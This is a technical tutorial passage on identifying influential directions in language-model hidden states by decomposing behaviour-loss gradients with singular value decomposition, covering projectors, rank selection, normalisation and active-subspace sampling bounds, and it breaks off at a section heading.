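# Finding influential directions in language models from gradients of their hidden states

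## Hidden states, gradients and singular vectors

A language model turns text into numbers, transforms them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After each layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token position, called the hidden state. In current models, this vector usually has several thousand entries. Researchers can alter it while the model runs. Some alterations change what the model writes, but many do almost nothing, so a practical question is which of the thousands of directions in which a hidden state can move will change a given behaviour.

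To answer this, a researcher can choose a number that measures the behaviour and use calculus to compute how much that number changes when the hidden state changes slightly. After repeating this over many prompts, the researcher applies singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, to find the few directions that affect the number most on average. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the method to suppress toxic text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used it to find which part of an intervention was changing a model's multiple-choice answers.

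### From tokens to probabilities

The models in question are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the transformer's computation as a running sum, often called the residual stream. The model starts with a stored vector of d numbers for each token. Each layer then adds two more vectors to it. One comes from the attention block, which mixes in information from the same position and earlier ones, and the other comes from the feedforward block, which works on one position at a time. So at any position

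new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feedforward output.

If we add a vector to a hidden state at layer 10, it therefore remains a term in the sum at layer 30, although it also changes what the layers in between compute. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of dimension d = 4096, so a 100-token prompt gives it 3,200 hidden states.

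The model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary from the final hidden state h. Each token has its own unembedding vector u, a row of the output matrix, and its logit is the dot product u·h. (Most models rescale the hidden state just before this step; "final hidden state" here means the rescaled one.) The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits does not change the probabilities, since only differences between logits matter. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it is a convenient measure of how much more likely the model makes one token than another.

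The next token depends on the logits at the last position of the prompt. Only this position has access to the whole prompt, because positions in these models cannot attend to later ones. Much of the work on hidden states focuses on the last position.

### The gradient as a measure of sensitivity

To find which directions matter for a behaviour, we first measure the behaviour with a number, the behaviour loss L. The term "loss" comes from training, and a high L isn't necessarily bad. L might be the negative log-probability of a particular token. Gao and colleagues use the difference between the logits of two answer letters, such as "A" and "B", at the position just before the answer.

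Now keep the prompt and the model's weights fixed, and treat the hidden state h at one layer and one position as the thing that varies. The remaining layers turn h into L, so L is a function of d numbers. Its gradient g is the list of d partial derivatives, each of which gives the rate at which L changes when one entry of h changes and the rest stay put. For a small change e to the hidden state,

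L(h + e) ≈ L(h) + g·e.

If v is a direction (a vector of length one), g·v is the directional derivative, the rate at which L changes as h moves along v. It equals the length of g times the cosine of the angle between g and v, so it is greatest along g and zero for any direction perpendicular to g. In high dimensions, nearly every direction is close to perpendicular to g. The cosine between g and a random direction is typically about 1/√d in size, or 1/64 when d = 4096. So a random nudge to the hidden state typically changes the loss, to first order, about 1/64 as much as an equally long nudge along g.

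The gradient is the direction of steepest change only among steps of the same Euclidean length, as Gao and colleagues specify. It isn't adjusted for how much hidden states naturally vary in each direction. If they vary a hundred times more along one axis than along another, a step of a given length may be trivial along the first and enormous along the second.

The approximation also fails for large steps. A worked function in *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of methods for computing derivatives, is small enough to check by hand:

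y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

Here y is 11.652 and the gradient is (5.5, 1.716). If x₁ increases by 0.1, the linear formula predicts 12.202, and the true value is 12.201. If x₁ increases by 1, the formula predicts 17.15, and the true value is 17.06. The second step is ten times longer than the first, and its error is nearly eighty times larger. Calculus alone can't determine how long a step can be in a language model before the formula becomes too inaccurate, so this has to be tested by experiment.

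The formula is exact at the final hidden state, h. Let L be the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Then L is the dot product of h with the difference between the two unembedding vectors. The gradient is therefore that difference for every prompt, and the formula holds for steps of any size. At earlier layers, the hidden state passes through nonlinear functions before it affects L, so the gradient generally varies from prompt to prompt. We therefore need a way to summarise many gradients at once.

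### One backward pass

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, called backpropagation in machine learning, computes all 4,096 derivatives in one backward pass, which avoids changing each entry of the hidden state slightly and rerunning the model each time. The computer first runs the function forwards and stores the intermediate values. It then works backwards from the output, using the chain rule to find how sensitive the output is to each intermediate value. In the example above, x₂ affects y through both the product and the sine, so the backward pass adds their contributions, 2 and about −0.284 respectively, to get about 1.716. The same pass also gives the derivative for x₁.

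The backward method takes a fixed multiple of the computation needed to run the function, however many inputs the function has. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* puts the multiple below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5. The difference between these estimates is small compared with a factor of 4,096. In the survey's benchmark, with only 50 inputs, the backward method took about twice as long as the function alone, and the nudging method took about 29 times as long. The backward method needs extra memory, since the stored values have to stay available until the backward pass has used them.

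Hidden states are intermediate values in the model's forward pass, so a single backward pass can compute the gradient of L with respect to the hidden state at every layer and position.

Gradients have been used to measure sensitivity for some time. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) differentiated an image classifier's score with respect to the pixels of an image and displayed the result as a "saliency map" showing which pixels most affected the score.

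### Gradients of weights and gradients of hidden states

A hidden-state gradient is taken with respect to a hidden state, with the model's weights held fixed. Most discussion of gradients in machine learning concerns the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, of which there may be billions. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against that gradient. These changes affect every prompt the model later receives, whereas a change to a hidden state lasts for one run.

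Weight gradients are related to hidden-state gradients. Suppose a weight matrix W multiplies an input vector x to give an output a. At one token position, the gradient with respect to W is the gradient with respect to a, written as a column, times x, written as a row. A weight gradient therefore has two factors, the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's output and the input the layer received. If weight gradients lie mostly in a few directions, either factor could be responsible, so this result alone doesn't show that hidden-state gradients do the same. Singh and colleagues cite work on gradients in training among their reasons for decomposing hidden-state gradients. That work is a reasonable motivation, but it is indirect evidence about hidden-state gradients.

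### Projectors

An orthogonal projector gives the part of a vector that lies along a chosen set of directions. Let v₁ to vₖ be mutually perpendicular vectors of length one, and let V be the matrix with these vectors as columns. The orthogonal projector onto their span is P = VVᵀ, where Vᵀ is the transpose of V (its rows and columns exchanged). For any vector h, Ph is the part inside the span and h − Ph is the part outside.

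With one direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product of v and h is 2, so the part of h inside the subspace spanned by v is 2v = (1.2, 1.6), and the part outside is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting the inside part again leaves it unchanged. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths, 4 and 1, add up to 5, the squared length of h. We can therefore measure the share of a vector's squared length that lies in a subspace, which here is 4/5, or 80%.

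P has two uses in experiments. Subtracting Ph from a hidden state h removes the state's component along the chosen directions. Applying P to another vector, such as one a researcher plans to add to the model, splits that vector into a part along those directions and a remainder, which the researcher can test separately.

### Singular value decomposition

The directions come from the singular value decomposition, which *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) introduces geometrically. Multiplying every unit vector in the plane by a matrix turns the circle they form into an ellipse. The paper's running example is the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (−0.5, 1.5). The long half-axis of its ellipse has length 2.26 and is the image of the input direction at 34.1 degrees. The short half-axis has length 1.55 and is the image of the input direction at 124.1 degrees. These input directions are the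 right singular vectors of A, and the two lengths are its singular values.

The input directions are perpendicular, even though A skews most right angles. The same pattern holds in more dimensions. The first right singular vector is the direction that A stretches most, the second is the direction it stretches most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The decomposition is written A = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are the right singular vectors, the diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values, and the columns of U are the directions of the ellipse's axes.

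The squared length of Av is vᵀ(AᵀA)v, so the square matrix AᵀA determines which direction A stretches most. The right singular vectors of A are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, the vectors that AᵀA rescales without turning, and the singular values are the square roots of the corresponding eigenvalues. In the example, AᵀA has rows (4.25, 1.25) and (1.25, 3.25). Its eigenvalues are about 5.10 and 2.40, and their square roots are again about 2.26 and 1.55.

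The N rows of the gradient matrix G are hidden-state gradients from many prompts, each scaled to length one. Multiplying G by a direction v gives N dot products, one per gradient, and the squared length of the result is the sum of their squares. The first right singular vector of G is the unit vector v that maximizes this sum, so it is the direction that best aligns with the gradients as a group.

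Because of the squaring, a gradient and its exact opposite contribute equally to the sum, and if v is a right singular vector then so is −v. The decomposition therefore gives an axis of sensitivity but not which way along it the loss increases. The axis itself is ambiguous when singular values are equal. Agron works through the case in which AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the circle maps to a circle and no direction stands out. When two singular values of G are close but not equal, a slightly different sample of prompts can rotate the individual vectors a good deal while barely changing their span, so it is usually safer to interpret the span.

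This method is similar to principal component analysis, which *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) derives from the same decomposition. One difference is that principal component analysis first subtracts the average row. The formulas of Singh and colleagues and Gao and colleagues omit this step, so if the average gradient is not zero, it may account for much of the first singular vector.

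### Steering vectors, and prediction against change

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher scales and adds to a model's hidden states during a run to change its behaviour without changing its weights. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make one without gradients, called contrastive activation addition (CAA). The researchers run the model on pairs of examples, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite, and average the difference between the two hidden states. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions that differ only in the final answer letter. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding their vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the answer matching that behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45.

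CAA finds directions from the values of hidden states, while the gradient method finds them from how the output responds to changes in those values. The two methods can give different directions. Suppose two entries of the hidden state always rise together when a passage is hostile, but the later layers use only the first. The second entry then predicts hostile output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output. A difference of averages points equally along both entries, whereas the gradient points only along the first. Singh and colleagues raise this problem with earlier work on toxicity, arguing that directions found from activation statistics may predict toxic text without causing it. Real hidden states seem to carry information that the output does not show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites studies that recovered, from intermediate hidden states, facts that the model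 had been instructed not to reveal.

However, a direction with a large gradient need not be one that the model uses in normal operation. If an entry of the hidden state stays constant on all ordinary text, it predicts nothing, but the gradient will still give it a large weight if the later layers would respond strongly to a change in it. The gradient also describes only infinitesimal steps, so to show that a direction controls the model over a realistic distance, someone has to make the change and observe the result. Even if the change works, the direction may not represent a concept such as toxicity, and may only shift the scores of a few words.

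## From individual gradients to a subspace: the procedure step by step

Turning many gradients into a few directions takes seven steps.

1. Choose a behaviour loss L.
2. Choose a set of examples, a layer and a token position.
3. For each example, run the model forwards and then backwards to get the gradient of L with respect to the hidden state at that layer and position.
4. Divide each gradient by its length.
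5. Stack the results as the rows of the gradient matrix G, which has N rows (one per gradient) and d columns.
6. Compute the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ.
7. Choose a rank k and keep the first k right singular vectors. Their span is the dominant subspace, and P = VₖVₖᵀ is the projector onto it.

Singh and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both follow these steps, but they differ on nearly every choice within them.

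| Choice | Singh and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour loss | log-probability of a token that made the text toxic | difference between the logits of two answer letters |
| Examples | toxic tokens in the model's continuations of 2,000 prompts | at most 64 training prompts for each of three pairs of labels |
| Layer | the last | about three quarters of the way up |
| Position | just before the toxic token | just before the answer |
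| Rank k | 1,024 | 4 to 16, depending on the model |

### A small example

Suppose the hidden state has three entries and four examples give these unit gradients:

(1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0), (0, 0, 1).

The first three mostly agree, and the fourth is perpendicular to all of them. The first diagonal entry of GᵀG is the sum of the squares in the first column, 1 + 0.64 + 0.64 = 2.28. The other two are 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 and 1. The off-diagonal entries are zero, because the 0.48 from the second gradient cancels the −0.48 from the third. So

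GᵀG = diag(2.28, 0.72, 1),

and the right singular vectors are the coordinate axes. The diagonal entries add up to 4, the number of gradients, as they must when every row has length one. The first axis therefore holds 2.28/4 = 57% of the squared length, the third axis 25% and the second axis 18%. With k = 1, the dominant subspace is the first axis and its captured fraction is 57%. With k = 2, it is the plane of the first and third axes, and the captured fraction is 82%.

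Subtracting βPh from a hidden state h removes the dominant subspace from it, and β sets the strength of the removal. With k = 1, h = (2, 1, 1) and β = 0.5, Ph is (2, 0, 0), and the new hidden state is (1, 1, 1).

### Choosing the behaviour loss

At the final hidden state, the gradient of a token's log-probability has a simple formula. For a token y with probability p and unembedding vector u, it is

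g = (1 − p)(u − ū),

where ū is the average of all the other unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities of their tokens. A step along g therefore makes y more likely relative to whichever tokens compete with it in that context. The gradient of a logit margin such as "A" minus "B" involves only those two letters. A change that raises both letters equally, so that the model is more likely to reply with a letter at all, leaves the margin untouched but raises the log-probability of each letter.

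Neither loss measures a behaviour as broad as toxicity. Singh and colleagues generated continuations of up to 20 tokens, scored each one from 0 to 1 with a toxicity classifier, and then masked its tokens one at a time. They kept a token if masking it lowered the score by at least 0.5. The classifier's scores determine which rows enter G, but the gradients do not pass through the classifier, so G describes only which changes make the selected tokens more likely. A continuation whose hostility is spread over many ordinary words contributes no rows if masking any single token lowers the score by less than 0.5. The exact threshold seems not to matter much, since values from 0.3 to 0.8 changed the final toxicity figure by at most 0.3.

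A third option is the loss of a whole text. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied ways to stop a model from acquiring a bad trait during training. Their loss is the negative log-probability summed over every token, including the prompt. Below the last layer, the hidden state at one position affects the next token and, through attention, all the later ones, so its gradient combines all these effects. If a researcher adds the same vector εv at every position, the chain rule gives

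dL/dε = Σₜ gₜ·v,

where gₜ is the gradient at position t. The whole-text loss therefore suits an intervention that runs throughout a text, while a margin suits a single decision. Its drawback is that most tokens in a hostile text are ordinary words, so the sum also reflects grammar and subject matter. At the last layer, each hidden state affects only the next token, and the whole-text loss gives the same gradients as separate token losses.

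A researcher also has to decide whether to compute gradients at the model's ordinary hidden states or at altered ones. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) adds a steering vector v, scaled by α, to the hidden states, computes a loss from the probabilities of chosen target tokens, and differentiates that loss with respect to v. When v is added at a single position, the result is α times the gradient with respect to the hidden state, evaluated at the steered state. This gradient measures the model's sensitivity after steering, which may differ from its sensitivity before.

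### Choosing examples, layer and position

Most published work uses late layers. *UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to stop code models from reproducing memorised training code. It scanned every layer of two models and chose layer 23 or 24 of 28 in one and layer 28 or 29 of 32 in the other, depending on the data. The last layer has the simplest gradients, but a change there can alter only the scores for the next token. A change at an earlier layer passes through more computation and can affect later positions directly, but the gradients there vary more from prompt to prompt.

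A gradient describes changes at its own position, so the resulting subspace may not work at other positions. *HeadEdit* (2026) has a similar problem, though it builds its subspace from differences between hidden states instead of gradients. It extracts the subspace from hidden states inside finished completions but applies it at the end of the prompt or early in generation. The paper treats whether the subspace is already usable that early as an empirical question.

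Some rows of G can also be linear combinations of others. Gao and colleagues compute three margins for each prompt: A minus B, B minus C, and A minus C. The third margin is the sum of the first two, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. With 192 prompts, G would have 576 rows, of which at most 384 would be linearly independent. For the same reason, the smallest rank they consider is 2.

### What normalising does

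Dividing each gradient by its length gives every example the same weight. If the fourth gradient in the small example were (0, 0, 10) and went into G without this step, GᵀG would be diag(2.28, 0.72, 100), and the third axis would hold 97% of the squared length. That one example would determine the first singular vector, even though the other three gradients lie mostly along the first axis. Any length above √2.28, or about 1.51, would be enough to put the third axis first.

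Token losses easily produce differences of this size because of the factor (1 − p) in the formula above. If one token has probability 0.1 and another has probability 0.99, the first gradient is 90 times longer, other things being equal. Without normalisation, the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability would have almost no effect on the decomposition, which would be a serious defect for a researcher who wants to suppress them.

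After normalising, G no longer shows how strongly each example responds. An example whose loss hardly changes under any small step counts as much as one whose loss changes a great deal. A very short gradient may also be largely rounding error, which normalising scales up to the same length as every other gradient. Shan and colleagues keep their gradients at their original lengths because they choose a direction by the change in loss it should produce, which depends on those lengths.

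Normalising the rows also doesn't correct for directions in which all the gradients are large. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) addresses this problem for gradients with respect to the weights by rescaling the directions before decomposition, using an estimate of the loss's curvature. Otherwise, directions of high curvature would dominate the result. The seven steps above don't include such a correction.

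### Sign

The subspace does not depend on the sign of each row, so it is the same whether the behaviour loss is a log-probability or its negative. If the first gradient in the small example were (−1, 0, 0), the first axis would still account for 57% of the squared length, but a step of length one along it would, to first order, lower one loss by 1 and raise two others by 0.8 each.

Choosing one of the two directions along an axis takes extra information. When Gao and colleagues steer with the first singular vector alone, they choose the sign that agrees with the average gradient. Shan and colleagues choose the sign that should make the memorised code less likely after their update, averaging over the hidden states the update will affect. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, also has to choose a sign for principal components of hidden states. It projects positive and negative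 examples onto the component and reverses it if the positive examples score lower on average.

### Centring

Unlike principal component analysis, the procedure does not centre the rows by subtracting the average gradient. In the small example, that average is (0.65, 0, 0.25), and subtracting it would change the first direction from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.66, 0, −0.75). To first order, a step along this new direction raises the first three losses and lowers the fourth, so it describes the main difference between the examples rather than what most of them share.

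The effect of centring is clearest for a single logit margin at the final hidden state, where every prompt gives the same gradient. Subtracting the mean gradient makes every row zero, leaving nothing to decompose. Without centring, one direction captures 100% of the squared length, and it is correctly identified as the direction that affects the margin.

Leaving the average in therefore makes sense when the aim is to find what controls a behaviour. Shan and colleagues also leave their gradients and hidden states uncentred. However, a high captured fraction for the first direction may mean only that the gradients have a large average, which a researcher could have found without a decomposition.

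### Choosing the rank

Singh and colleagues set k to 1,024 for every model, following an earlier detoxification method. Using a fixed k requires no extra data, but the fraction of the space it covers depends on the model's width. Mistral-7B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, so 1,024 directions cover a quarter of the space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 25% of a gradient's squared length.

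GPT-2 Medium's hidden states have only 1,024 entries, so a "toxicity subspace" of 1,024 perpendicular directions fills the whole space, and P is the identity matrix. The study used β = 0.1 for this model, so removal multiplies the entire hidden state by 0.9. At the last layer, this multiplies every logit by 0.9 and leaves the order of the candidate tokens unchanged. Singh and colleagues found almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium and attributed this to the limited capacity of small models, but the choice of k is a simpler explanation.

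Another drawback of a large k is that removal acts on the 1,024th direction as strongly as on the first, even if the gradients have only a small component along the 1,024th. This happens because the singular values determine which directions enter the subspace but do not appear in P.

Gao and colleagues choose the rank k using validation prompts that they left out of the decomposition. They compute unit gradients on these prompts and measure the average captured fraction for k = 2, 4, 8 and 16. They take the smallest k that reaches 90%, or 16 if none does. This gave k = 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, 8 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

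This rule needs separate prompts because any N gradients fit inside a subspace of at most N dimensions, so a decomposition can capture all of its own rows even if it captures none of the next prompt's gradient. Using separate prompts requires some extra backward passes, and the 90% threshold is still a convention. In the small example, an 80% threshold gives k = 2 and a 90% threshold gives k = 3. The average can also hide examples that the subspace misses. With k = 1, the captured fractions for the four gradients are 100%, 64%, 64% and 0%.

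Engineers who study simulations use a closely related method, active subspaces, to find the combinations of inputs that affect a result most. They decompose the average of ggᵀ over many gradients, which for unit gradients is GᵀG divided by N. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) calls thresholds on the cumulative share "not well-justified" for this purpose. It recommends looking instead for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, because the estimated subspace's accuracy depends more on the gap than on the size of the eigenvalues. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) makes it a rule to cut at the largest gap. *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026) also links the subspace's accuracy more to these gaps than to cumulative measures.

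For the small example, the eigenvalues are 2.28, 1 and 0.72. The largest gap comes after the first, so the rule gives k = 1 and leaves 43% of the squared length outside the subspace. That would be a poor choice for claiming that the subspace contains most of what affects the behaviour. The captured fraction is the relevant number for that claim, so the objection to thresholds seems too strong. Whether a new sample of prompts would give the same subspace depends on the gap and on the number of gradients, which *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) suggests should grow in proportion to k times the logarithm of d. It makes sense to report both the captured fraction and the gap.

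*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which decomposes shifts in a model's internal activations rather than gradients, measures the gap as a ratio of successive singular values and also reports an "effective rank". The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum. It equals the number of singular values if they are all equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero. The small example has an effective rank of 2.9 out of a possible 3, so its gradients are not really low-dimensional, even though a cutoff at the largest gap would keep only one direction.

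### Removing the subspace from a hidden state

Removal replaces h with h − βPh. For a small β, the loss of an example with gradient g changes by about −β g·Ph, so the effect depends on the hidden state as well as the gradient. Take the first axis of the small example as the subspace, with β = 0.5 and h = (2, 1, 1). If the four losses kept these gradients throughout the step, they would change by −1, −0.8, −0.8 and 0. If h were (−2, 1, 1), removal would move it to (−1, 1, 1) and raise the first three losses by 1, 0.8 and 0.8. If h were (0, 1, 1), removal would leave it and the losses unchanged. High sensitivity along an axis therefore doesn't guarantee that removing the axis will change the behaviour, or do so in the intended direction.

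Shan and colleagues build this dependence into their choice of direction. For a unit vector u, removing a fraction η of each state's component along u changes the average loss by about

−η × the average of (u·h)(g·u),

where h and g are the hidden state and gradient of the same example. Their aim is to raise the loss on memorised code, so they choose the u that makes the average as negative as possible. It is an eigenvector of the symmetric matrix (HᵀG + GᵀH)/2N, where H holds the hidden states as rows and G holds the gradients at full length. A removal can raise the average loss only if the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is negative.

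This calculation gives a better reason to expect removal to work than the decomposition of G alone, which doesn't account for where the hidden states lie. However, it is still local and treats each state as if it changed separately. The paper doesn't claim that it guarantees an increase in the loss of a full sequence. The final system also differs from plain removal, because a separate detector determines which hidden states to change and by how much.

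Singh and colleagues also choose the strength β separately for each model, using 0.5 for Mistral-7B, 0.6 for a fine-tuned version of it, 0.3 for GPT-J-6B and 0.1 for GPT-2 Medium. They prove that removal leaves a hidden state unchanged if the state is perpendicular to the subspace. With k = 1,024, this protects ordinary text only weakly, because a randomly oriented state in Mistral-7B would have about a quarter of its squared length inside the subspace, and few real states are likely to have none.

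### Splitting a vector

The projector can also split an existing steering vector v into a part inside the subspace, Pv, and a part outside it, v − Pv, so that each can be tested separately. The split depends only on the subspace, not on the particular singular vectors. If Q rotates the k basis vectors among themselves, the new projector is (VₖQ)(VₖQ)ᵀ = VₖQQᵀVₖᵀ = VₖVₖᵀ, the same as before.

Suppose v = (3, 4, 0) and the subspace is again the first axis. The inside part is (3, 0, 0), with 36% of the squared length, and the outside part is (0, 4, 0). To first order, adding v raises the average loss by 1.95, all of it from the inside part. The outside part raises the second loss by 2.4 and lowers the third by 2.4, which cancel in the average. Reporting only average effects could hide these changes.

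The parts of the vector inside and outside the subspace usually differ in length, which alone could make their effects differ. Gao and colleagues therefore also test each part after rescaling it to the length of the full vector. As controls, they test random vectors built from the natural variation of the hidden states and projected into or out of the subspace. In their experiments, the part inside the subspace produced nearly all of the effect on answer letters.

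### Steering along the average gradient

To push a behaviour in a chosen direction, a researcher can rescale the average of the unit gradients to a suitable length and add it to the hidden state, without any decomposition. To first order, this step gives the largest average increase in the loss of any step of the same length. In the small example, a step of length one along the average gradient raises the average loss by 0.70, compared with 0.65 along the first singular vector.

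The average, unlike the singular vectors, depends on the sign of each row. Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, and if they cancel completely, there is no average direction, even though the model may be highly sensitive along that axis. Gao and colleagues avoid mixing signs by computing a separate average for each pair of labels, always using the target letter's logit minus the source letter's. They then rescale each average to the length of the corresponding CAA vector so that differences in length don't affect the comparison.

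### Computing and memory costs

G contains N × d numbers. For 10,000 gradients of width 4,096, that is about 164 megabytes at four bytes per number. When N is larger than d, the decomposition takes a small multiple of N × d² operations, where N × d² is about 170 billion in this example. When N is smaller, it takes a small multiple of N² × d. If G is too large to store, the computer can add each gradient's contribution to GᵀG and discard the gradient. The running total takes 67 megabytes however many gradients there are, but forming GᵀG loses some precision in the smallest singular values.

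Running the model takes more computation than decomposing the gradients. A model with 7 billion parameters performs roughly 1.4 trillion operations in one forward pass over a 100-token prompt, so decomposing all 10,000 gradients takes about as much computation as running one or a few prompts. Because the weights are fixed, the backward pass can stop at the chosen layer. For a token loss at the final hidden state, the formula given earlier replaces the backward pass with one multiplication by the output matrix.

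Prompts in the same batch do not affect one another, so one backward pass on the sum of their losses gives a separate gradient for each prompt. This does not work for several losses on the same prompt. Three answer-letter margins need two backward passes, and adding the two resulting gradients gives the third.

Once the subspace is fixed, the model can run without gradients. Removing the subspace takes about 2kd multiplications per token. With d = 4,096, that is 8.4 million for k = 1,024 and 65,536 for k = 8. On Mistral-7B with k = 1,024, Singh and colleagues found that the time per generated token rose by 3%, from 16.45 to 16.94 milliseconds.

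## What the mathematics guarantees

The theory behind this method comes from work on active subspaces in engineering. *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* traces the name to a 2010 doctoral thesis by Russi, who applied the idea to chemical kinetics. Paul Constantine and co-authors then developed much of the theory. The paper's solar-cell model has five inputs, but its maximum power depends mostly on one linear combination of them, so an engineer can study the maximum power by varying one number.

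### The average outer product

If g is a gradient written as a column, its outer product with itself, ggᵀ, is a d by d matrix. The theory of active subspaces starts from the average of this matrix,

C = E[ggᵀ],

where E stands for the average over some distribution of inputs. In a language model the inputs are hidden states, and the researcher determines their distribution by choosing the prompts.

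C is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Let v be an eigenvector of length one with eigenvalue λ, so that Cv = λv. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ and substituting the definition of C gives

λ = vᵀCv = vᵀE[ggᵀ]v = E[(g·v)²].

Each eigenvalue is the mean of (g·v)², the squared directional derivative along its eigenvector v. If an eigenvalue is zero, the derivative along v is zero at essentially every input. For a simulation whose inputs fill a box, the output must then be constant along v. The hidden states that real prompts produce don't fill a region, so a zero eigenvalue only shows that the loss is flat along v at those states.

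When each gradient is scaled to length one, (g·v)² is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and v. The eigenvalues of C then sum to one, and the sum of the first k is the average captured fraction for the dominant k-dimensional subspace. With N sampled gradients, GᵀG/N estimates C, so the right singular vectors of G estimate the eigenvectors of C, and the squared singular values divided by N estimate its eigenvalues. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* credits Russi with finding the subspace through a singular value decomposition, but the gradients there are not rescaled.

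These guarantees hold only on average, which Teixeira Parente (2019) calls a crucial qualification in *A Probabilistic Framework for Approximating Functions in Active Subspaces*. Suppose 90% of a researcher's prompts lead to insults and 10% to threats, and the gradients of the two groups lie along perpendicular axes. The eigenvalues are then 0.9 and 0.1, and a subspace with k = 1 misses the threats entirely. If the proportions were reversed, it would miss the insults instead, even though the model is the same.

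### How many gradients to collect

*Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* recommends

N = α × k × log d

gradients for estimating the first k eigenvalues, with α between 2 and 10 and a natural logarithm. For k = 16 and d = 4,096, this gives about 270 to 1,330 gradients. The width of the model matters little, since doubling d raises the number by only a twelfth.

Gao and colleagues used at most 192 training prompts per model, which is enough by this rule for the models where they chose k = 4 or k = 8. For Qwen2.5-7B they chose k = 16, which requires 270. Each prompt gave three gradients, but these are not independent, so counting prompts is safer. A rank of 1,024, as in the toxicity study by Singh and colleagues, would require about 17,000 to 85,000 gradients. Their 2,000 prompts would have to yield more than eight toxic tokens each to reach the lower figure.

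The rule is a rule of thumb, and it comes from problems much smaller than a language model. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* lists applications with between 5 and 100 inputs. Holodnak, Ipsen and Smith (2018), in *A Probabilistic Subspace Bound with Application to Active Subspaces*, proved an explicit bound that holds for any independent random vectors of limited length. It therefore doesn't matter that each prompt in a language model effectively defines a different function of the hidden state. For unit gradients, their result reduces to

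N ≥ (128 λ₁ / 3s²Δ²) × log(4 / (δλ₁)).

Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of C, Δ is the gap between the kth eigenvalue and the next, s is the largest acceptable sine of the angle between the estimated and true subspaces, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The formula does not include the dimension d.

Suppose the first direction holds 50% of the squared length and the second holds 10%, and we want to be 95% sure of finding the first to within 30 degrees. The bound requires about 2,700 gradients. If the second direction instead holds 46%, the bound requires about 270,000, because the gap is ten times smaller and the number of gradients grows with the inverse square of the gap. The rule of thumb gives 17 to 83 gradients in both cases, since it doesn't depend on the gap.

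The bound covers the worst case, and far fewer gradients are often enough. Holodnak and colleagues describe it as conceptual because it depends on eigenvalues that are unknown in advance. In practice, a researcher can check the subspace's stability with the bootstrap, which *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* recommends repeating 100 to 10,000 times. Each repetition draws N gradients from the original N with replacement, recomputes the subspace, and measures the sine of the largest angle between the new subspace and the original. The sine ranges from 0 to 1, and lower values indicate a more stable subspace. When a prompt supplies several gradients, it makes sense to resample whole prompts. The bootstrap can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the original sample.

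### Gaps between eigenvalues

A two-dimensional case shows why the gap matters. Let the true C be diag(0.5, b), so that the first axis is the leading eigenvector, and suppose sampling error adds 0.02 to each off-diagonal entry. The leading eigenvector of the estimate is off by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 0.04 / (0.5 − b).

If b = 0.1, the sampling error turns the eigenvector by about 3 degrees. If b = 0.48, the same error turns it by about 32 degrees. If b = 0.5, any nonzero off-diagonal error turns it by 45 degrees. Similarly, the error in the subspace is in general at most 4λ₁ε/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁), where ε is the relative error in the estimate of C.

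The only eigenvalue gap in this bound is the one between the last direction kept and the first discarded, so two nearly equal eigenvalues at the top do not weaken it if the researcher keeps both directions.

A missing gap also reduces the captured fraction only slightly. In the case with b = 0.48, the true leading eigenvector captures 50% of the squared length, and the estimate that is 32 degrees off still captures 49.4%. A small gap therefore matters mainly for interpreting the directions or comparing them between two models.

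Some functions have no gap between any of their eigenvalues. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* gives the example of f(x) = |x|², for which all the eigenvalues are equal. The gradient is 2x, so the gradients are spread evenly over all directions, and any k directions capture a share k/d. Yet the function is simple, since it depends only on the length of x. The decomposition finds only structure that lies along straight directions, so finding none doesn't show that a behaviour is complicated.

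### The closed form at the last layer

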